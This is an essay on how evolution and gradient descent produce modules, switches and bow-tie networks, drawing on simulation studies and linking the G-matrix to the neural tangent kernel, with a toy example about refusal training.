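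Darwin's finches are an example. Some species have large beaks like nutcrackers and others have small ones like forceps. According to Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, many different mutations can change a beak's shape by altering the concentration of a single substance that guides its growth. The finch's own development coordinates the rest, so evolution did not have to coordinate many small, separate changes to the upper beak, the lower beak, the skull and the muscles. More generally, according to an article in Scientific American, each module has a few elements that act as control knobs, so a change to one small part can alter a whole organ.

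Gerhart and Kirschner believe that most new animal traits of the past half-billion years arose through changes in how old components are regulated. Exceptions such as the proteins of hair and bone involved new components as well as new regulation. Genetic evidence supports the claim that the components are old. About 79% of mouse genes have recognisable relatives outside the chordates (the group that includes all vertebrates), and 23% have relatives even in bacteria and similar single-celled organisms. Sea anemones and humans both have roughly 20,000 to 25,000 genes, only about five times as many as the bacterium *E. coli*, so much of the difference between animals must come from how they use their genes. This evidence does not establish that weak linkage is the main reason the components are easy to recombine.

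### Goals that change but share parts

Biologists cannot rerun the history of animals under different conditions, so they have used computer simulations to find out when evolution produces modules and switches. Most of these simulations follow a design that Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon introduced in 2005. A population of small networks evolves to perform a task that changes from time to time while its sub-tasks stay the same.

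Their best-known task imitates a retina with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) describes how each half can show 16 patterns, eight of which count as objects. The network has to report whether there is an object on both sides. An engineer would build one detector for each side and combine their answers. Evolution towards this fixed goal usually produces a tangled network with no separate detectors. But when the goal alternates between "an object on both sides" and "an object on either side", the networks become modular. The two goals need the same detectors and differ only in how they combine the answers.

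Parter and colleagues asked whether networks with this history also adapt more easily to goals they have never met. They evolved circuits made of simple logic gates, with a string of bits as the genome that specifies the wiring. One goal was

$$(x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (w \text{ XOR } z),$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. In the fixed condition this goal never changed. In the varying condition, the goal switched every 20 generations over a run of 100,000, for example by replacing one XOR with EQ, which is true if both inputs are the same. This replacement reverses the correct output for eight of the 16 possible inputs.

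Within a few thousand generations, circuits in the varying condition could adapt to each switch with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Circuits from the fixed condition needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. Parter and colleagues then looked for positions in the genome whose contents changed whenever the goal changed. In one circuit, two positions accounted for most of the response, each for a different goal. The researchers call such positions genetic triggers and regard them as a simple form of weak linkage, since a tiny change selects between two states already built into the circuit.

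The effect does not depend on logic gates, because it also appeared in simulations of RNA, a molecule that folds into a shape determined by its sequence. When the target shape alternated between one with a closed hairpin and one with an open loop in the same place, molecules evolved that a single mutation could switch from one shape to the other.

To test new goals, they mixed equal numbers of individuals from the two conditions and let them compete. If evolutionary history made no difference, each group would win half the time. When the goal combined familiar sub-goals in a new way, descendants of the varying condition won about 68% of runs with RNA and 75% with circuits. When one sub-goal was entirely new, they won about 70% of runs with circuits but had no clear advantage with RNA. With random goals, neither group had an advantage. Varied goals therefore made the circuits easier to redirect,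 but only towards goals with the same structure as earlier ones.

The circuits became evolvable mainly through reduced pleiotropy, meaning that mutations had less effect on modules other than their own. A typical mutation's effect on other modules fell from 0.04 to 0.01 of the largest possible change, while its effect on its own module rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. In RNA, the effect on other modules barely changed, but the effect on a mutation's own module rose from 0.28 to 0.36. Kirschner and Gerhart had also expected evolvable populations to carry more genetic variation, but these populations carried less, so their evolvability was a property of each individual.

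The easily redirected circuits usually used more gates than the task required. When Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and added even a slight penalty for extra gates, the circuits lost their evolvability within a few tens of generations. Changing the goal randomly did not make circuits evolvable either. The population typically ended up with no good solution for either goal. When two unrelated goals happened to have solutions a few mutations apart, the population could switch between them but adapted poorly to new goals.

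Varied demands can also produce switches in other models, though more easily in some than in others. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the rapid appearance of modules in a model simple enough to solve with equations. Huizinga and colleagues describe a simulation by Kouvaris and others in which the environment favoured abstract insects with different combinations of front wings, hind wings and antennae. A wing was useful only if all its parts were present. Eventually, mutations switched whole wings or antennae on and off and never produced part of one. But this happened only under fairly strict conditions, including the right rate of environmental change.

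Huizinga and colleagues found something similar in a system with no set goal. They studied Picbreeder, a website where visitors "breed" images by choosing the ones they like. Each image's genome is a small network. In some images, a single mutation changed one meaningful feature and left the rest alone. These images tended to have more modular genomes and better descendants. Nobody varied the conditions experimentally, so it is hard to say which of these properties caused the others.

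### A cost for connections

Modularity can also evolve without changing goals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, doubted that environments change in the right way, and often enough, to explain all the modularity in nature. They tested a simpler explanation, that a network might become modular as a side effect of keeping its connections few and short. This helps an animal, for example, because a nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a long one delays the signal.

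They used the retina task with the fixed goal of detecting an object on both sides. In one condition, they selected networks only for performance. In the other, they also selected for less wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The wiring criterion counted only a quarter of the time, so performance remained more important. They ran each condition 50 times for 25,000 generations.

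A standard measure of modularity, $Q$, is the share of connections that fall within modules minus the share expected if the connections were random. In a network with 20 connections and two modules of equal size, about ten connections would fall inside the modules by chance, which gives a $Q$ of zero. If 18 do, $Q$ is 0.4. The networks in the experiment had a median $Q$ of 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs belonged to different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none without it.

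The modular networks were also easier to redirect. Clune and colleagues took networks that performed perfectly and changed the goal to detecting an object on either side. Networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of three generations, compared with 65 for the others. For the opposite change, the medians were 12 and 222.5. The connection cost still applied after the goal changed, so it may have helped during the adaptation as well as before it.

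None of the networks had faced a change of goal until then, so evolvability can appear without a history of changing goals. Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each level of modularity and cost, and found networks that performed perfectly but were not modular at all. This helps explain why selection for performance alone did not produce modules, since networks could perform perfectly without them. The two explanations are compatible, and combining a connection cost with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

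### When modules do not take over

The results also depend on details of the simulation that have little to do with the theory. *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* (Qin, Gedeon and McKay, 2018) uses another well-known model, designed by Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner. Ten genes activate or repress one another, and the network has to return to a target pattern of activity after random disturbances. After 500 generations, it also has to maintain a second pattern, in which five genes behave as before and the other five do the reverse. Links between the two groups now make it harder to maintain both patterns, so one would expect the network to split into two modules.

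In Qin and colleagues' first experiments, modularity fell after they added the second target. They had used a common search method that copies the ten best networks unchanged into each new generation and selects strongly among the rest. When they switched to a method with weaker selection, modularity rose, as it had in the original work. Even then, only a minority of the networks were modular, whereas in nature a whole species usually shares a modular body plan.

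Qin and colleagues could often take a successful network that was not modular, delete every link between the two groups by hand, and get a better one. They could not fully explain why the search had missed this improvement. Their result does not contradict Kashtan and Alon's earlier findings, because Kashtan and Alon switched between goals, whereas Qin and colleagues added a target and kept the old one. But it does show that evolution can fail to produce modularity even when modularity would help.

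Organisms can also be easy to redirect without having modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts evolving against parasites while their target pattern alternated. The hosts became very sensitive to mutation, which let them innovate, but their modularity did not increase under any settings in the main model. Modules and switches are therefore separate outcomes, and finding one does not show that the other is present.

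### Many inputs, few controls

Modularity keeps an organism's parts separate, but many biological networks also bring signals together in a bow-tie, where many inputs reach many outputs through a narrow middle. Connecting each of 100 inputs directly to each of 100 outputs takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 links, while connecting them all through one middle element takes only 100 + 100 = 200.

The saving comes with a restriction. If the inputs are $s_1, \dots, s_{100}$, the middle element computes one number from them, and each output is a fixed multiple of that number:

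$$m = \sum_{j=1}^{100} b_j s_j, \qquad v_i = a_i m.$$

Doubling $m$ doubles every output. Changing the middle element therefore moves all the outputs together, and nothing can move them independently. A second middle element lets the outputs move in a second pattern and brings the number of links to 400. The bow-tie uses fewer links than direct connection until there are 50 middle elements.

Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2015) collect many examples in *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology*. Cells break down a wide range of nutrients into 12 small molecules, from which they build everything else. In mammals, fewer than ten signalling pathways connect hundreds of possible signals to thousands of genes. During development, a single "selector" gene often combines information from many genes that mark positions in the embryo and starts a self-contained programme that uses many other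 genes. Changing when or where a selector gene is active can alter the body considerably, so biologists think new forms are likely to originate in these genes.

To find out when evolution produces a bow-tie, Friedlander and colleagues simulated populations of 100 networks, usually with five layers of six nodes. The goal was a table specifying how strongly each output should respond to each input. The result depended on the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows you can choose so that none is a combination of the others. Suppose three outputs should respond to three inputs with strengths (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9). The second and third rows are multiples of the first, so the rank is one, and a single middle element that computes $s_1 + 2s_2 + 3s_3$ can supply all three outputs. If the third row were (0, 0, 1) instead, the rank would be two and the network would need two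 middle elements.

A low rank makes a bow-tie possible but not inevitable, because many densely connected networks produce the same outputs. Whether a bow-tie evolves depends on how mutations change the links. When each mutation multiplied the strength of a link by a random number close to one, the narrowest layer had exactly as many active nodes as the goal's rank in about 80% of runs. When each mutation added a random number instead, 94% to 97% of runs ended with a middle layer wider than the rank. Under multiplication, links that weaken tend to stay weak, whereas addition keeps restoring them. Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplication is closer to how real mutations affect molecules. The same group reported in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013) that the choice of mutation rule also affects whether modules evolve.

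Bow-ties also appeared in nonlinear networks, which are more realistic. These networks had to produce four outputs from a four-pixel image, but all four depended on just two facts: whether the left column contained a dark pixel and whether the right one did. With multiplying mutations, 75% of successful runs had a layer with only two active nodes, compared with 45% with adding mutations.

Itoh, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the evolution of bow-tie architecture in signaling networks*, reproduced the original result but found that it depends on how strong the links are when the simulation starts. If the links were weak at first, a narrow middle appeared early in evolution for goals of every rank, including those that ultimately needed all six nodes. The goal's rank determined only whether the middle stayed narrow. If the links were strong at first, a bow-tie usually failed to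 form even for a goal of rank one. Itoh and colleagues conclude that bow-ties are a side effect of evolution rather than an adaptation. They also found that adding inputs and outputs over time can narrow the middle even when the links start out strong. Both studies found that a narrow middle lasts only if the task needs few independent signals, but their explanations for why it appears differ.

### Strong at the edges, weak in the middle

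A bow-tie tolerates most disturbances at its edges. In the example with 100 inputs, losing one input leaves the other 99 connected to every output. A new input needs only one link to the middle to reach all the outputs, so the network can respond to new conditions without changing its existing links. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* attributes the immune system's flexibility and robustness to the bow-tie's ability to accept very different inputs.

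If the middle element fails, however, all 10,000 routes from inputs to outputs fail. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* suggests that such weak points could explain why organisms that cope with most disturbances are still vulnerable to agents that have evolved to attack them. Random damage usually hits one of the many elements at the edges, but a pathogen that evolves alongside its host can specialise in attacking the few in the middle.

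Evolution cannot easily fix this weakness, because any change to the middle affects many processes at once. When Friedlander and colleagues let their simulated networks grow, the nodes in the original middle usually stayed there. They infer that the middle of a biological bow-tie should be among its oldest parts, though this has not yet been tested.

### What the theory predicts

These simulations contain no living tissue, so the theory makes predictions for any system that has adapted to varied demands. If the demands change but are still made of the same parts, the system should develop a module for each part, and small changes should switch between them. The switches should be much simpler than the responses they trigger, and they should work even where the response doesn't belong, as *eyeless* did on a fly's leg. It should be easy to redirect the system to new combinations of things it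 can already do, but not to arbitrary new behaviour. If the demands stop varying and complexity is a disadvantage, the switches should disappear.

When many different inputs need the same few responses, signals should converge on a narrow middle, forming a bow-tie. The width of the middle should depend on how many independent distinctions the responses require, not on how many kinds of input there are. Changing the middle should then affect many outputs at once.

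Finding a switch does not confirm that varied demands produced it. Penalizing connections made networks easy to redirect even under a single fixed goal, and weak initial links produced a narrow middle regardless of the task. A fair test would compare systems that differ only in how varied their demands were. It would also need to check which new demands each system adapts to quickly, because the advantage that Parter and colleagues found disappeared when the new goals were random.

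## How can a process without foresight favour ease of later change?

Natural selection acts on existing differences in survival and reproduction. If a mutation would help an animal's distant descendants adapt faster, that future benefit does not help it spread now. Training a network has the same limitation, because gradient descent follows only the loss, the penalty for errors on the current examples. If evolution or training does produce systems that are easy to redirect, something other than the future benefit has to explain it.

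*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes a dilemma. If an organism's development tends to produce useful variants in environments its ancestors never met, selection seems to have anticipated the future. But if development only produces variants that suited past environments, this is ordinary adaptation, and there is no separate "evolution of evolvability" to explain. The conventional answer, according to the paper, is that selection cannot adapt a lineage to an environment it has not yet encountered.

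### By-product or adaptation?

Evolvability changes over time. Mutation rates and the way traits vary together both differ between species and depend partly on genes. *The Evolution of Evolvability* (Kounios, 2020) gives the example of monkeys, whose forelimbs and hindlimbs are about equally long. Mutations that lengthen one pair tend to lengthen the other. In apes, including humans, this link is weaker, which may have allowed long arms to evolve for life in trees and long legs for walking upright. But the later usefulness of a weaker link doesn't explain why it weakened.

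Sceptics suspect that evolvability is usually a by-product. The protein Hsp90, for instance, helps other proteins keep their shape, which hides the effects of many mutations. Under stress it hides them less well, so new variation appears just when a population may need it. This effect may not have evolved as a reserve for emergencies. Bergman and Siegal found that most genes can release hidden variation when disabled, so the effect seems to be a general property of gene networks. Helping other proteins keep their shape is also enough to explain why Hsp90 exists.

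The same doubt applies to modules. *The road to modularity* (Wagner, Pavlicev and Cheverud, 2007) described the main open problem as whether modules arise through selection or because mutation is biased towards producing them. Simulations have since shown that modules can appear when selection favours only good performance and less wiring.

Spare copies of a gene can also accumulate by chance where extra DNA barely reduces fitness, and one copy can later take on a new function while another keeps the old one. The blog Fruit of Preterition, which applies evolutionary theory to neural networks, describes Michael Lynch's *The Origins of Genome Architecture* (2007) as the leading case for such "non-adaptive complexity".

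The by-product view explains how evolvability can change without selection for it, but not why it should improve. As Watson and colleagues point out, if nothing favours long-term success, changes in development seem just as likely to obstruct later adaptation as to help it.

### Competition between lineages

Selection can favour evolvability directly if the environment changes often enough for more evolvable individuals to benefit while they are still competing with less evolvable ones. In simulations by Draghi and Wagner (2008), more evolvable mutants were more likely to take over a population, and less evolvable mutants found it much harder to invade populations that were already highly evolvable. The second effect mattered more. Both appeared with and without recombination, the mixing of genes between individuals.

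The same thing happens in bacteria. A gene that raises the mutation rate can spread because it stays in the same genome as the useful mutations it causes. In sexual species, recombination soon separates the gene from those mutations. Andreas Wagner (2022) notes more generally that selection on evolvability alone is indirect, and therefore weaker than selection on present fitness.

A toy model from Fruit of Preterition shows how competition between lineages can look like foresight even when none of them plans ahead. Some tribes live in a garden, where each generation they have a 99% chance of multiplying tenfold and a 1% chance of dying out. Others live on a heath, where they always grow by 10%. Average growth is far higher in the garden, but a garden tribe has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 1,000. After long enough, nearly all the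 surviving tribes live on the heath.

### Evolution as associative learning

The most developed reply to the paradox is that evolution can generalise in the same way that learning systems do, which doesn't require lineages to compete over evolvability. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios, Clune and colleagues, 2016) argues for this by analogy with learning. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's emails also works on this year's, even though these had no influence on the training, because spam has regularities that persist. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) extends the idea to ecosystems and to the origin of new kinds of individual, and *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) also draws on machine learning to explain evolvability.

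In the simulation by Kounios and colleagues, an organism has two sets of genes. The first, $\mathbf{G}$, sets the starting level of each trait. The second, a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, sets how strongly each trait raises or lowers every other trait during development. Development begins with $\mathbf{P}(0) = \mathbf{G}$ and runs for ten steps:

$$\mathbf{P}(t+1) = \mathbf{P}(t) + \tanh\big(\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{P}(t)\big) - 0.2\,\mathbf{P}(t)$$

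The function $\tanh$ keeps each influence between −1 and 1, and the last term makes every trait fade by a fifth at each step. If $\mathbf{B}$ is zero, each gene controls one trait and the traits don't affect one another.

Fitness depends on pairs of traits. Some pairs raise fitness when both traits are high or both are low, and others when one is high and the other low. These requirements often conflict, so evolution can get stuck on a local peak, where every small change lowers fitness even though much better combinations exist.

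In one task, 100 traits represented the pixels of a ten-by-ten picture of concentric squares. Fitness depended only on comparisons between neighbouring pixels. Of the $2^{100}$ possible pictures, only the target and its negative satisfied every pair. Another task had 40 traits with random preferences, which usually cannot all be satisfied at once.

Evolution ran in episodes. Each began with new random values of $\mathbf{G}$, which mutated for thousands of generations while selection kept every improvement. At the end of the episode, selection made a very small change to $\mathbf{B}$, and the next episode kept the changed $\mathbf{B}$. Restarting $\mathbf{G}$ represents a period without selection on these traits, during which they drift. Evolution ran for 1,600 episodes on the picture and 4,000 on the random task.

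Changes to $\mathbf{B}$ spread because they raised fitness immediately. The fitness formula rewards stronger traits as well as good combinations. A positive link between two traits helps when both are high, because it makes each stronger, and when both are low, because it pushes each lower. If one is high and the other low, a negative link helps. Selection therefore strengthens positive links between traits that go together, which is the same rule simple neural networks use to learn associations.

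Suppose three traits reach these peaks in four episodes: (+, +, −), (−, −, +), (+, +, +) and (−, −, −). Each trait is high half the time, so its average is zero and carries no information. Traits 1 and 2 match in all four episodes, so their link grows each time, while traits 1 and 3 match in two and differ in two, so their link cancels out. A mutation that raises trait 1 will now tend to raise trait 2 as well. Past selection has changed which variations arise easily, although it never rewarded ease of change.

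### What the simulated networks learned

In early episodes on the picture task, evolution produced patches that were correct internally but clashed where they met. The patches grew in later episodes, until evolution found only the full picture or its negative. Evolution never found either in 1,000 attempts without gene interactions, but with the fully evolved $\mathbf{B}$ it succeeded from all 1,000 random starting points.

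After the first episode, the matrix recorded one mediocre solution. After 100 episodes, it closely matched the preferences between neighbouring pixels that define fitness. By the end, it also contained suitable links between distant pixels, although the fitness formula includes no such links. The number of starting points that would develop into the full picture grew even before any episode had reached it. So the network had combined the common features of many imperfect solutions into a better one that no episode had yet produced.

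With random preferences, the evolved networks reached good peaks more reliably than direct evolution did, but their best peaks were ones that direct evolution had also found. The evidence that evolved networks can find something better comes from the picture task, where all the preferences agree on one answer.

The picture task also has a link to control directions, which follows from the equation itself. Write the target picture as a list $\mathbf{x}$ of +1s and −1s. The ideal matrix for producing it is $b\,\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\mathsf T}$, where $b$ is a positive strength, and the evolved matrix came to resemble this plus the preferences between neighbours. With the ideal matrix,

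$$\mathbf{B}\mathbf{P} = b\,(\mathbf{x}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{P})\,\mathbf{x}.$$

Every pixel now responds to the same number, $\mathbf{x}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{P}$. If this number is positive, development pushes all 100 pixels towards the picture, and if it is negative, towards the inverted picture. Differences in any other direction fade to about 11% of their starting size over the ten steps. If the links are strong enough, the position along one direction in genotype space determines which of two complete phenotypes develops.

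Such a network is easy to switch between two states but hard to move anywhere else. In a separate test, Kounios and colleagues held $\mathbf{G}$ at the target and let only $\mathbf{B}$ evolve, and eventually about 90% of random starting points developed into that one picture. This makes the organism robust, but it would also make it less evolvable if evolution only ever visited one peak. Learning from many peaks lets the network keep their common structure without fixing on any one of them. $\mathbf{B}$ has to change slowly for the same reason.

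The result resolves the paradox under particular conditions. The "future" in these simulations was an unvisited peak on the same fitness landscape, so the simulations don't show adaptation to a new kind of demand. Fitness also had to depend on simple relationships that the network could represent, and it had to keep rewarding stronger traits. Kounios and colleagues agree with the sceptics that evolvability is a by-product of selection for present fitness, but they show that it can still improve systematically under these conditions.

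### When chance outweighs selection

A single genotype represented the whole population in that model, and every improvement spread, however small. In real populations, chance also affects which individuals leave descendants. If a mutation changes fitness by a fraction $s$, selection can reliably favour or remove it only when

$$|s|\,N_e \ge 1.$$

Here $N_e$ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with as much random fluctuation as the real one. The threshold is standard in population genetics. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* draws on results by Haldane, Fisher, Kimura and others to treat selection as a noisy signal, with $N_e$ setting the ratio of signal to noise.

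With an effective population of 10,000, the threshold is a fitness difference of 0.01%, or $sN_e = 1$. Suppose a mutation to one chemical pathway improves a single output and raises fitness by 0.002%. Then $sN_e$ is only 0.2. In the simplest model of asexual reproduction, a helpful mutation is about $e^{2sN_e}$ times as likely to take over the population as an equally harmful one. Here that ratio is about 1.5, so selection can barely tune the pathway.

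If the pathway instead acts through a shared middle that reaches 20 outputs, and the mutation improves each of them by the same amount, the total benefit is 0.04%. Then $sN_e$ is 4, and the helpful mutation is about 3,000 times as likely to take over as its harmful counterpart.

Fruit of Preterition proposes this as one reason bow-ties evolve. Pathways too weak for selection to tune individually can gain influence by acting through a common middle, though they lose fine control over single outputs. The blog calls this a "coalition of the invisible". As selection improves the pathways around the middle, more comes to depend on the middle, which makes the arrangement harder to undo.

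The amplification works only if changing the outputs together is beneficial. If the same mutation helped 12 outputs and harmed eight, the net benefit would be 0.008% and $sN_e$ would be 0.8, below the threshold again. This fits the simulations in which a narrow middle lasted only when the task needed few independent signals. But the bow-tie argument is verbal and has not been simulated. Varying only the population size could test it, since smaller populations should gain more from a shared middle.

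The blog suggests, more tentatively, that the middle of a bow-tie may have evolved to be so fragile because fragility eliminates harmful mutants quickly, before they use up selection that could act on something else. It gives this explanation about a 30% chance. The simpler alternative is that the fragility is incidental.

### Does the paradox return?

A middle stage shared by many pathways makes good mutations easier to select, but it also makes bad ones more damaging. If we say that a pathway joins this stage because selection will be able to tune it better later, we are again using a future benefit to explain the change.

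Fruit of Preterition answers that noise can protect a variant with a small immediate cost $s$ until its larger benefit $\delta w$ arrives. This requires a population too small to select reliably against the cost but large enough to select for the benefit:

$$\frac{1}{\delta w} \le N_e \le \frac{1}{s}.$$

Suppose the environment changes every 1,000 generations, and a poorly adapted lineage has 2% lower fitness. A lineage that readapts 50 generations sooner gains an average fitness advantage of 2% × 50/1,000 = 0.1%. If its flexibility lowers fitness by 0.005%, a population of 10,000 is large enough for selection to act effectively on the advantage, which takes about 1,000 individuals, but too small for it to act effectively on the reduction, which takes about 20,000.

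In this example, though, regular environmental change favours the flexible variant, much as in Draghi and Wagner's simulation, and noise contributes little. Over 1,000 generations, the variant's disadvantage would reduce its odds against its rival by only about 5%, so it would survive to the next change even in an enormous population. The author calls the derivation very heuristic and claims only that such effects can exist in principle.

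In the comments on a follow-up post, a reader objected that a variant which makes other mutations easier to select usually spreads because it is directly beneficial. The reader allowed exceptions, such as strong selection in asexual organisms, or a variant that stays closely linked to the genes it affects. The author agreed that selection probably rarely favours evolvability over present fitness, and said the argument was instead meant to address how a population can gain useful variation without giving up fitness now.

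One proposed answer is that many genetic changes have almost no immediate effect. A spare gene copy wastes a little DNA, but usually too little for selection to remove it. The copies can later diverge, producing families of receptors that share a basic structure but respond to different molecules. This argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require selection for evolvability. It is also close to the sceptics' view, with chance explaining why these changes persist long enough to become useful.

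## Does the biological theory carry over to gradient descent?

To a first approximation, evolution and gradient descent follow the same equation, in which a matrix determines how the system responds to outside pressure. In evolution, this is the G-matrix, which describes how much each trait in a population can respond to selection and which other traits change with it. In gradient descent, it is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on some outputs changes the others. If the two matrices are equivalent, theories of how evolution shapes the G-matrix might also explain how training shapes the neural tangent kernel.

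### Deriving the G-matrix

Russell Lande's equation, from 1979, predicts how selection changes a population's average traits in one generation:

$$\Delta\bar{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{G}\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ lists the average value of each trait. The selection gradient $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ lists how steeply fitness rises with each trait if the others stay the same. $\mathbf{G}$ contains the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere.

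The equation follows almost directly from the definition of an average, as Frank (2025) shows in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. Suppose offspring inherit their parents' traits exactly, and an individual with traits $\mathbf{z}$ has relative fitness $w = 1 + \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf{z} - \bar{\mathbf{z}})$. The next generation's average weights each parent by $w$, so it shifts by the average of $w(\mathbf{z} - \bar{\mathbf{z}})$. The 1 in $w$ contributes nothing, because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. The other term contributes $\mathbf{G}\boldsymbol{\beta}$, because $\mathbf{G}$ is the average of $(\mathbf{z} - \bar{\mathbf{z}})(\mathbf{z} - \bar{\mathbf{z}})^{\mathsf T}$.

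With one trait, this is easy to check. If half the population measures 1 and half measures 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. If their relative fitnesses are 0.9 and 1.1, fitness rises by 0.1 per unit of the trait. The new average is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.1. The increase of 0.1 equals the variance, 1, times the fitness slope, 0.1.

The next step is to express $\mathbf{G}$ in terms of genes. Let $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ be a list of numbers describing the genome, and let $J$ be a matrix with one row per trait and one column per gene. Each entry is the amount by which that trait changes per unit change in that gene. A small genetic change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ then alters the traits by $J\boldsymbol{\delta}$. If such changes average zero and have covariance matrix $M$, the covariance of the traits is

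$$\mathbf{G} = J M J^{\mathsf T}.$$

This step treats the variation in a population as if it came straight from mutation. In real populations it also depends on past selection and chance, so $\mathbf{G}$ can differ from what new mutations alone would produce.

### The same equation for a network

For a network, let $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ be the weights, $\mathbf{z}$ the outputs, and $J$ the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. Gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. By the chain rule, $\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L} = J^{\mathsf T}\nabla_{z}\mathcal{L}$. The outputs therefore change by approximately

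$$\Delta\mathbf{z} \approx J\,\Delta\boldsymbol{\theta} = -\eta\,J J^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{z}\mathcal{L}.$$

The matrix $K = JJ^{\mathsf T}$ is the neural tangent kernel. If mutation affects every gene independently and with the same variance $\sigma^2$, then $M = \sigma^2 I$ and $\mathbf{G} = \sigma^2 K$. The negative loss gradient corresponds to the selection gradient, and the learning rate to the mutational variance. *Fruit of Preterition* bases its comparison of evolution with deep learning on this correspondence.

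A network with two outputs and three weights shows what the matrix does. Let the outputs be its tendencies to refuse requests about malware and requests about harassment, and let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = JJ^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Training only on malware requests applies the pressure (1, 0), and the outputs move in proportion to (5, 3). Refusal of harassment requests rises 60% as much as refusal of malware requests, although no training example mentioned harassment. To raise refusal of malware requests without changing refusal of harassment requests, training would have to apply the pressure (5, −3), which discourages refusing harassment requests.

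The easiest and hardest changes are along the eigenvectors of $K$, the directions in which the response points the same way as the pressure. Pressure of (1, 1) produces a response of (8, 8), and pressure of (1, −1) produces (2, −2). The eigenvalues, 8 and 2, are the strengths of these responses, so the same amount of pressure moves the two outputs four times as far together as apart. The third weight affects neither output, like a neutral gene. *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (Bauer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in models of gene regulation, where some combinations of parameters can vary widely with almost no effect on performance.

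In this notation, pleiotropy means that a column of $J$ has several large entries, as the first column does here. Modularity means that $K$ splits into blocks with near-zero entries between them. Whether it does is an empirical question. Ponkshe et al. (2026) report in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that in five open models, the subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. This resembles a large off-diagonal entry, though they did not measure the kernel.

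The match also depends on $M$. If the second gene in the example varied four times as much as the others, $\mathbf{G}$ would have 8s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the link between the two traits would disappear. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight. That rescaling takes the place of $M$, so the plain kernel $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ does not fully describe which changes such an optimiser makes easily.

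The shared equation is weak evidence that the biological theory carries over to gradient descent, because almost any process that improves by small steps will fit it. Frank fits natural selection, Newton's method, Adam and Bayesian updating into one formula, and describes it as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis. Comparing how $\mathbf{G}$ and $K$ change over time is more informative.

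### How training changes what is easy

If $J$ never changed, training would amount to linear regression with a fixed set of features. In real networks $J$ depends on the weights, so every step slightly changes how the outputs respond to the next step.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved a case simple enough to follow exactly, a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. They split the task into modes, each pairing a pattern in the inputs with the pattern in the outputs that it predicts. Let $s$ be the strength of this relationship in the data and $u$ the strength the network has learned so far. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are small and suitably arranged, each mode develops separately:

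$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. The factor $s - u$ is the remaining error. The factor $2u$ is the kernel for that mode. This is because $u$ is the product of a weight $a$ in the first layer and an equal weight $b$ in the second, which makes the kernel $a^2 + b^2 = 2ab$.

For example, two modes with strengths 4 and 1 that both start at $u = 0.001$ are equally easy to change at first, with kernels of 0.002. When the network has half learned the stronger mode, the weaker one is still below 1% of its final value. By the end, training has raised the kernels to 8 and 2. Both modes are now easier to change, and the stronger one is four times as easy to change as the weaker, although the loss has no term for ease of change. In simulations, a nonlinear network followed similar learning curves, but Saxe and colleagues caution that this probably depends on the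 task.

Their starting weights already lined up with the modes, so only the strengths had to grow. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, started from small random weights and found that the directions form first. While the weights are still small and the loss has barely fallen, the kernel develops a large component along the function the network has to learn. After that, the kernel mostly just grows in scale. They call this "silent alignment" because it doesn't show in the loss curve.

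They measure alignment with

$$\frac{\mathbf{y}^{\mathsf T}K\mathbf{y}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,|\mathbf{y}|^2},$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ lists the target outputs and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the kernel. In the refusal example, a target of raising both outputs has an alignment of 0.97, and a target of moving them apart has 0.24. In one of their experiments, a two-layer network learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The alignment settled at around time 50, while the loss did not start to fall until around time 300.

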